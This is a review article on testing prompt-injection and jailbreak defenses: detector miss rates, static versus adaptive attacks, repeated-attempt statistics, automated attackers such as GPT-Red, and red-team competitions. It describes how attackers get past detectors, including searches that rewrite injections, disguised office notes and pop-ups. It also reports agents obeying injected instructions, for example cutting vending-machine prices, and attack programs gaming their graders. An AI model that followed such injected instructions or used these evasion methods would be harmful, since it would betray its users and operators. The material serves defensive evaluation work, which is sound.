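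Cunningham and colleagues use two detectors in sequence. In a month-long trial on production traffic, a probe that takes little compute passed about 5.5% of requests to a classifier that takes more, and the system used both scores to decide whether to refuse. The final refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier Anthropic system. Per million requests, that means about 55,000 second checks but only about 500 refusals. A 5% false-positive rate is therefore acceptable in a first detector if its alarms lead only to another check. However, this system has a narrow target. Ordinary users probably seldom write anything close to a request for help with nuclear weapons, whereas an injection detector has to handle harmless emails that tell someone to ignore the previous message.

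## What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

A detector's miss rate depends on which attacks the test includes, just as its false-positive rate depends on the choice of benign inputs. Most published tests use a static attack set, a fixed list that people wrote without knowing which defense it would test. *PIDS-Bench* describes the attacker this assumes as one who picks from six known types of injection, gets no feedback from the detector and never revises a failed attack.

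### How an attack gets onto a list

Before an attack can appear on a list, someone has to find it, publish it and label it as an attack. Most of the jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks during 2023 and voted on whether they worked. The researchers left out attacks that take several messages and those with no slot for the user's own request, which left 76 jailbreak templates. For each day of the ten months, they drew ten templates at random, favoring those with many or fast-rising votes, and gave each a different harmful request, producing 3,000 prompts in total.

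A second source, JailbreakHub, supplied 2,674 supposed jailbreaks, not counting duplicates, but the researchers kept only about 900. Many of the others were role-play stories that worked for only one purpose, and some were harmless or contained no jailbreak.

Lists of attacks chosen by vote favor those that worked on the models of the time. HiddenLayer argues that such lists become outdated because model developers fix the weaknesses and detector developers train on the published attacks, which inflates detection rates. It also warns that attacks from hacking contests often have narrow goals. For example, many of the 602,000 rows in the HackAPrompt dataset contain attempts to make a model announce that it has been "PWNED". HiddenLayer sells security testing, so it benefits from doubts about free datasets, but it also calls public benchmarks essential for transparency.

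Collecting attacks from real traffic avoids some of these problems but creates another. *BrowseSafe++* took most of its injections from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, but only from pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. An injection that got past both could not enter the benchmark this way, so a detector that misses the same injections would probably score better on the benchmark than in use.

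### Three detectors on five kinds of test data

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how well three released detectors work when the attacks change but the threshold doesn't. The three were version 2 of Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the 399 benign prompts in deepset's dataset, then used that threshold on all five test sets.

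One set was deepset's own data, and another was a public collection of jailbreaks. Two came from BIPIA and add an instruction to the end of an email or table. The instruction inserts a scam or misinformation in the "harmful" set and changes the form of the answer in the "hijack" set, for example by asking for emoji, a translation or encoded text. The fifth set, NotInject, has no attacks, so it has no miss rate.

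| Attacks | Number | Protect AI missed | Prompt Guard 2 86M missed | Prompt Guard 2 22M missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| BIPIA, harmful | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| BIPIA, hijack | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed anywhere from 1% to 69% of attacks at the same threshold. All three detectors did best on jailbreaks, which are close to what their developers trained them to catch.

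The three detectors still missed between 96% and 100% of the hijack attacks when Biswas reset their thresholds to flag 1% of BIPIA's own benign documents. Protect AI's detector had an AUC of 0.42 on this set, so a benign document scored higher than one with an injection more often than not. A general language model acting as a judge had an AUC of 0.91, but it missed 80.5% of the hijack attacks at the threshold from deepset's data. It flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents at that threshold, so a lower one would have caught more attacks.

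The text around an instruction causes part of the failure. Protect AI's detector gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Length did not cause the drop, since the instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 when surrounded by the same amount of meaningless padding. A list of standalone prompts would not reveal this weakness.

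The two BIPIA sets are small, come from one source and always have the instruction at the end. The documents also had a median length of only 19 tokens, so longer emails might give different results.

The miss rates also depend on what counts as an attack. Biswas first used all of BIPIA's text attacks, then removed many that were ordinary requests, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to let them through. A detector is arguably right to let through a request for emoji too, especially Prompt Guard 2, which targets only explicit overrides. But a company that wants its assistant to ignore every instruction in an email would count all of these as misses.

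### Missed attacks that look safe

A detector's score can influence what happens to an input even when it doesn't trigger an alarm. For example, a company might send borderline cases to a person for review. Biswas therefore measured how confidently the detectors passed the attacks they missed. If M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the score of attack i, severity is

S = (1/|M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the attacks in M

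A severity near 1 means the detector gave the missed attacks scores close to zero. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever a detector missed at least ten attacks, the minimum Biswas required.

This result is less striking than it sounds, because a missed attack always scores below the threshold t, so its severity must be above 1 − t. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so the severity of its missed attacks had to be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was between a thirtieth and a half of the threshold. The low scores still matter in practice, because a company that reviewed only inputs with scores between, say, 0.1 and 0.9 would not have looked at any of these attacks.

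A common check on a detector's confidence can hide the problem. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often inputs turn out to be attacks, so that about one in ten inputs with a score of 0.1 is an attack. To calculate the pooled calibration error, a tester sorts all N inputs, attacks and benign ones together, into bins by score. With n_b inputs in bin b, the error is

Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in b − share of attacks in b|

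On the harmful BIPIA set, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a pooled error of 0.062, but a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have an error of only 0.072. The set has 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, and all 838 would land in one bin with an average score of 0 and an attack share of 60/838. With ten times as many benign documents, this detector's error would fall below 0.01, although it would still miss every attack. In general, m attacks with scores near zero can add at most m/N to the pooled error on a set of N inputs.

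On the 60 attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907. Because every input is an attack, the error is 1 minus the average score, so the average score was 0.093. The detector caught 47 of the 60 only because its threshold was so low. At a threshold of 0.5, it could have caught at most 11, because 12 scores of 0.5 or more would have raised the average to at least 0.1.

To find out whether the missed attacks were real threats, Biswas gave the BIPIA documents to two small Qwen models and asked for summaries, with no other defense in place. The models obeyed the injected instruction in 41% and 43% of cases, and almost never behaved that way on clean documents. The attacks that Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed worked about as often (38% to 44% of the time) as the ones they caught (37% to 46%). These two detectors missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked, and the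 smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97% or more. Many of the successful attacks did little harm in themselves. For example, the most reliable one made the model use emoji, and it worked every time.

### How detectors age

*JailbreaksOverTime* tested a detector as attacks changed. When the detector was trained only once, on prompts from the first month of the 2023 data, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own decisions, without new human labels, kept the average miss rate at 0.3% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without retraining, the detector missed 4.2% at the same false-positive rate.

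This kind of retraining works only if new attacks resemble old ones. The retrained detector caught only 12% of attacks from GCG, the program that appends random-looking characters to a request, and 9% from another program, AutoDAN. The gradual decline is partly simulated, because the researchers estimated each jailbreak's use from votes on a website.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial detector that the security company Sangfor deployed on March 30, 2026. By June, the company had identified 15 new kinds of threat that the detector needed to learn. The study covers six in detail: three jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three harmful topics, such as help with gambling. The table gives averages of the published F1 scores.

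| Test data | Original detector | After six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Six public benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.868 |
| Six new threats from customer traffic | 0.583 | 0.979 |

The updates raised the score by about 40 points on the new threats but by only 1.5 points on public benchmarks. A buyer who compared the two versions only on public benchmarks might have decided that the updates weren't worth installing.

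The original detector's low score on the new threats doesn't measure its performance on ordinary traffic, because the company chose threats that were getting past it. Some of the researchers also work for Sangfor. Some of the detector's failures were false alarms rather than missed attacks. It caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of benign ones.

### The case for fixed lists

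Testing a defense on a fixed list is cheap. The small text detector that comes with *BrowseSafe++* costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, so testing it on all 18,350 test pages would cost a little over $3. By contrast, running He and colleagues' two search programs on all their tasks could have taken more than 200,000 agent runs for each defense.

Fixed attack lists also make comparisons between models fair. *BrowseSafe++* tested 16 models on the same pages, and each attacked page has a clean copy that differs only in the injection. If an attacker instead rewrote the injections for each model, the results would depend partly on how well the attacker did each rewrite.

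Repeating the same test after every change also shows whether a fix has broken something else. Ming and colleagues' system releases an update only if its F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. The first version of the role-play update scored 0.935, so the system trained it further and raised the score to 0.984.

A poor score on a fixed list is strong evidence of a weakness, since an attacker could exploit it by copying text that anyone can download. A good score is harder to interpret, but it would still be valuable if most real attackers used known attacks.

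### What attackers use in practice

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, offer the best support for the idea that attackers reuse known text. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. After checking the matches, they had 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. The injections also tended to stay in place. Of the affected pages in the crawl with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

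However, the researchers found these injections by searching for 3,963 known phrases and variants, so they could not have found an attack with entirely new wording. Four of the ten most common templates also appeared on only one host each, so some of the repetition occurred within single websites.

The choice of phrases seems to matter a lot. The ten most common templates all tell a model to ignore or disregard its earlier instructions. In *BrowseSafe++*, which relied partly on a classifier to find injections, only 11% of the attacked pages belong to that type. The models it tested also seem to handle this familiar type more consistently. Converting pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, lowered detection by about 4 points for these attacks and by 14 to 16 points for three other types, although the full injection was still there.

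Google also searched a public web archive for known injection patterns and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote websites. It saw few advanced attacks and no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. This may be changing, since the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,100 injections meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material and 3,100 meant to expose bots, but only 13 meant to steal data. More than half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. A test that uses only emails and visible page text would not include these injections.

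Most injections from the wild also fail without a detector. Khodayari and colleagues tried 100 of them on 13 models summarizing web pages. The injections succeeded 3.9% of the time when the models received plain text and about 1% or less in the other formats. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. A detector that catches nearly all of these injections is mostly stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

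The evidence suggests that people reuse jailbreak techniques as well as exact wording. The three new techniques that Ming and colleagues found all resemble published attacks. After the detector trained on examples of the customer versions, its F1 on the published versions, which it had not trained on, rose from 0.71–0.82 to 0.92–0.97. Results on a fixed list can therefore give some evidence about attacks that aren't on it, provided they use the same techniques.

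A test on a fixed list directly measures how many of the listed attacks a detector caught at a given threshold on a given date. In Biswas's June 2026 study, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 392 of 396 published jailbreaks at a threshold of 0.004, but it also flagged 16.6% of the benign prompts in the same collection. The date matters even if attackers change nothing, because a detector that reads a model's activations can stop working properly when the model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), one model update raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% at the same threshold, with almost no change in AUC.

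## Results when the attacker adapts to the defense

When a detector blocks an attacker's message, the attacker can reword it and try again. A fixed list of attacks leaves out these retries, so testing them requires an adaptive attack, which someone designs or revises against the particular defense under test.

The two kinds of test measure different things. A static test estimates an average. Let m(x) be 1 if attack x gets through and 0 if it doesn't. For attacks drawn from a collection D, the test estimates

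miss rate = average of m(x) over the attacks in D

An adaptive test looks for a single input that works. Take a goal g, such as making an agent send a file to a stranger, and let A(g) be all the inputs an attacker could write for it. The defense is safe for that goal only if

max m(x) over all x in A(g) = 0

Nobody can try every input, so the tester makes a limited number of attempts and uses each result to choose the next input. The attack success rate is usually the share of goals for which the tester found at least one working input. The share of goals for which a working input exists is at least as high.

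Suppose there are a million ways to word an attack and a detector flags 999,000 of them. It would score about 99.9% on a random sample, but an attacker needs only one of the other 1,000. If a search can find one for every goal, the adaptive attack success rate is 100%, even though the detector and its threshold are the same.

### What the attacker can see and how often they can try

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the input would affect any internal value. An attacker with black-box access to scores can submit inputs and see the probabilities the model returns. At the third level, the attacker sees only the final output, such as a reply or a "blocked" message.

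A detector's score helps an attacker because it shows whether a failed rewrite came closer to the threshold. Companies can hide the score, but this does little if the detector is public, since an attacker can download a copy and test attacks on it in private.

The attacker's budget is the number of attempts or the amount of computing the attacker can use, and it varies widely between methods. GCG makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find one 20-token string to add to a request. The main search program that Nasr and colleagues used stopped after 800 queries.

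Researchers working on image classifiers learned in the 2010s to test defenses against attackers who adapt to them. Adversarial examples are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke published defenses against these images, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting them. Training classifiers on a fixed set of altered images didn't help for long, but searching for new ones at every training step gave some lasting protection.

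### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

In early 2025, Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defenses against indirect prompt injection. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), their adaptive attacks beat all eight, with success rates above 50%. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations studied twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these twelve defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

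The group used four kinds of search. Each generates attacks, tries them on the defended system and uses the most promising ones to generate better attacks.

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text and used them on only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The model got five tries in a session, saw the result of each, and ran 32 sessions per example.
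- Evolutionary search has a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite earlier attempts in batches of eight. A second model grades how close each one came on a scale from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers worked by trial and error in a contest with prizes.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack methods they expected to work best. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack program can learn to get a high automatic score without achieving its goal. One of their attackers did this by repeating a string many times.

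Seven of the defenses are add-ons that the researchers tested with several models in AgentDojo, a simulated agent environment. The static columns show how often AgentDojo's standard attack template succeeded, and the adaptive columns show the share of the 80 scenarios in which evolutionary search found a working attack.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
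|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
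| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(Protect AI's detector made some scenarios impossible by flagging the secret that the attacker was after. Its rates leave those out, which may be why one is higher than the rate with no defense.)

The static test couldn't measure any defense on GPT-5 Mini because the template never worked on that model. A developer who ran only this test could have reported perfect protection for a detector that did nothing. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both with no defense and with Prompt Guard.

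Prompt Guard did little to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, even against the template attack. It had done much better in Meta's own AgentDojo test, so its performance evidently depends on the agent, the threshold or the choice of attacks.

PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defense. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught almost none of AgentDojo's injections at a threshold that allowed few false alarms. Much of its resistance may therefore come from flagging so many inputs, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would remain if PIGuard were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

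The detectors did slow the search down. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it took a median of 13 queries without a defense, 21 with Prompt Guard, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard.

Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes and didn't openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions. A detector that sees only the note can't flag it without also flagging many real ones.

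The other five defenses needed different tests. RPO, which adds an optimized instruction to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks on HarmBench requests, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, failed against all of them. StruQ, another retraining method, failed in every case tested. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Data Sentinel checks whether a document can distract a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker got past it and made the protected model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. In their worst results, ten of the twelve defenses let through at least 90% of attacks. The exceptions were PIGuard and Data Sentinel.

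On a Llama model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON works, and in 95% when the search program had a full description of it.

The length of the search also affected the results. The attacker trained against Data Sentinel scored poorly at first, then found a few partial successes and improved quickly. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that the defense was strong.

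The twelve defenses did not include any in which the agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because an injection that can't change the plan is bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios. These defenses suit fewer kinds of task, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

### The human contest

The contest had 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. They wrote text for a tool to return to an agent, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text. Participants beat every challenge, though they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

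Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them made separate attempts while the search had one run per scenario. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search had a higher success rate than the other two.

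The contest's success rates per submission depend as much on the participants as on the defense. Against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded when Prompt Guard 2 screened the tool outputs. The higher rate more likely reflects differences in skill between the people who attacked the two versions than any help the detector gave them. The contest also rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variants.

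### A US government test of agent hijacking

Months before the twelve-defense study, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap for a model without a separate detector. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes AgentDojo tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

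CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They used some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office to write the attacks and tested them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Because the test tasks were separate, the attackers can't simply have found wording that fit particular tasks. The attacks also worked without adjustment in simulated banking, travel and Slack environments.

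CAISI also measured the effect of repetition by attempting each attack 25 times. The attacks covered five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated unchanged.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

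Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A 99% detection rate may only delay an attacker who can easily retry.

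For CAISI's result, with p = 57% and k = 25, the formula predicts success in all but about one case in a billion, but the measured rate was only 80%. The table makes the same comparison for newer models, using figures reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat (for Claude Opus 4.6) and Anthropic (for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol).

| Model attacked | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
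|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The main reason for the gap is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the formula works well for a single request but not for an average over many. If goal i has its own probability pᵢ, the average success rate after k attempts is

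1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

If an attacker has a 20% chance per attempt of achieving one goal and a 0% chance of achieving another, the average success rate for one attempt is 10%. Applying the simple formula to that average gives 93% after 25 attempts. The true average after 25 attempts is about 50%, because the attacker almost always achieves the first goal and never the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied data on jailbreaks of several leading 2024 models and found that a small share of requests had a very low but nonzero chance of succeeding on each attempt. As a result, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. If b were 0.5, halving that share would take four times as many attempts. A test with 100 attempts per request can't show whether the remaining requests are safe or would be broken after 10,000.

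In an extreme case from Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, an attack program made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. An operator would need to know both the overall success rate and the number of scenarios broken, because the overall rate doesn't show that about 8% of attempts worked in one scenario.

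Attempts can also lack independence because they are nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack that produced one fixed text per request and sent it 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off. The 100 attempts differed only through small side effects of processing them in batches. The paper recommends dividing the number of different responses to each request by the number of attempts. A value near 1 confirms that the attempts differed.

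An attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next. An operator can counter this by blocking an account after several alarms, which limits k.

### GPT-Red and stronger automated attackers

In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people collectively outperformed the search program. By July 2026, OpenAI had an automated attacker that did much better than human red-teamers in the company's own comparison. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker, a model trained by self-play to find new prompt injections. It earns rewards for making other models fail, while those models earn rewards for resisting and still completing their tasks. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods.

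OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about the same system, reports a test against GPT-5.1 on a copy of a public injection contest. GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios. It succeeded in 84% of them, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks in a close simulation of the system, then used them on the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

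OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model at the time, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is a large improvement against a strong attacker, but the same attacker was used for training and testing. Another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

Anthropic's July 2026 results provide a partial check. They use indirect injections from a red-teaming competition, which succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for the previous model, GPT-5.5, was 20.8%, so the new training seems to have made little difference on this test. This doesn't contradict the result being checked, which concerns direct injections. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its own Claude Opus 5 did best on the benchmark.

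### Defenses for web agents

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested agents that read and click on web pages. Their attacks are pop-ups that look like ordinary notices but lead to a malicious page or download. The attacker knows how the defense works but can't see its weights, and gets at most ten attempts per page. The first attempt is always the standard pop-up.

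The benchmark covers two types of agent, both running on the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Browser-use agents get a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links, while computer-use agents get only the screenshot. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as requesting the malicious file, before the defense stepped in.

| Defense | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
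|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not reported | 92.0% | not reported |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (gives the agent examples of resisting attacks) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Across all the defenses, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both types of agent. Adaptation explains only part of that figure, because most defenses had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. WARD-2B had stopped every attack in an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the attacker's goal. On browser-use agents, its failure rate against the new fixed pop-ups was 87.0%, and adaptation added only five percentage points.

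Adaptation made the biggest difference for SnapGuard. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check of the page's visual complexity, which had little to do with the attack. Changing the pages' wording and appearance removed most of that protection.

DeAction was the most effective defense for browser-use agents and ICD for computer-use agents, but attacks still succeeded about 70% of the time or more. Each defense did better against some attack goals. With DeAction, browser-use agents granted a malicious permission request in 43.3% of runs, and with ICD, computer-use agents typed something into a fake login page in 46.7%. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with browser-use agents, but only 5 of 60 with computer-use agents.

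Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on the benchmark's attack pages. No attacks on the fixed pages succeeded afterward, but the detector flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for browser-use agents and 38.9% for computer-use agents, up from 1.1% for both. The perfect score was measured on pages like those in the training data, without a new search for weaknesses in the retrained detector.

A fixed collection of attacks can still be a useful starting point for an adaptive test. *BrowseSafe++*, for example, comes with a program that tries each listed injection on the agent and, if the injection fails, revises it using the agent's responses. Testing the agent itself is important because some models recognized injections when asked to look for them but followed the same injections while working on a task.

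In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attack program tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds and eventually beat every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The one defense that held up was ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits this task because the developer knows in advance which secrets must not appear, but there is no similar list of all the harmful actions an agent might take.

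### Objections to adaptive tests

Some of these tests give attackers advantages they wouldn't have in practice. Anthropic calls the threat model in its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker practices on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and each failed attempt risks detection.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defenses work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers traditionally assume that attackers know a system's design and have plenty of computing power. In their view, a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way encryption is.

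Their results also weaken the objection, since the median successful search took well under 100 queries in most settings. Attackers may not need access to the target either. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and tried them unchanged on two others with the same defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in all 42 combinations. Still, an attacker who gets only one chance against an unfamiliar system will succeed less often than the attacks in these tests.

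Another objection is that researchers mostly test defenses one at a time, while companies combine them. If two detectors each miss 10% of the attacks on a fixed list and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for an input that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, although their tables cover each defense separately.

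Anthropic's tests give better evidence for combining defenses. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios against Claude Opus 5 alone and in 71 against Claude Mythos 5 alone. None succeeded against either model when Anthropic added probes that check incoming text and a classifier that checks the agent's actions. By the rule of three, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2% for attackers of the same skill and budget. It could be higher if attackers tailored their attempts to the probes and classifier.

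The benefit depends on which layers of defense a company adds. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, with 100 attempts per environment, older safeguards lowered the share of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. On coding tasks, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without probes and in 4 with them. The attack program in that test had practiced on earlier models, so one that practiced on Opus 5 might do better.

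A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was too weak. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a test can never prove a defense robust, and that at most testers can try hard to break it and fail. Their data show that relying on one attack method is risky. The search program failed in nine of the 29 scenarios it shared with the contest, and people succeeded in all nine. The same caution applies to PIPETTE's retrained agents, which were tested against only two search programs.

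A defense that has stopped thousands of attacks may still fail against a more sophisticated one. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made this point about a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for attackers like the ones who tried. Willison advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

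## What red-team competitions measure

A search program or a small team of testers can miss attacks that other people would find. A red-team competition offers prizes to anyone who can break a system, so that hundreds of people with different skills attack the same targets. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 such competitions since September 2024, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute have sponsored prizes. Gray Swan sells attack-testing and monitoring software, so it benefits when its competitions show that models are vulnerable.

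### How a competition works

In March and April 2025, for example, Gray Swan held the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, in which entrants picked an anonymous model and a scenario. Each scenario had an agent with simulated tools, rules the agent had to follow, and something the entrant had to make it do. In one, the entrant had to get an agent working as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. In another, the goal was to get an agent selling insulin to charge at least $350 a vial, ten times the legal maximum.

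Entrants wrote an attack, watched the agent's response and revised the attack if it failed. A panel of AI judges immediately decided whether each attempt succeeded. Entrants could appeal those decisions to human experts from the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The rules banned automated tools and required entrants to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest.

Half of the $171,800 in prizes went to the people with the most successes, and each entrant got credit for only one success per goal on each model. Another $45,000 came in pools that Gray Swan divided equally among successful attacks, so 3,000 successes would earn $5 each from a $15,000 pool. A further $25,800 went to the first entrants to achieve all of a week's goals on a model. The rest rewarded newcomers and people who found harmless requests that the agents refused.

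### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and entrants achieved all the attack goals. The table gives the average success rates.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Indirect injections | All |
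|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| An agent that adopts a forbidden objective | 7.0% | none | 7.0% |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect injections succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks, and almost nine times as often for forbidden actions. A detector that screens only the user's messages would miss the indirect injections.

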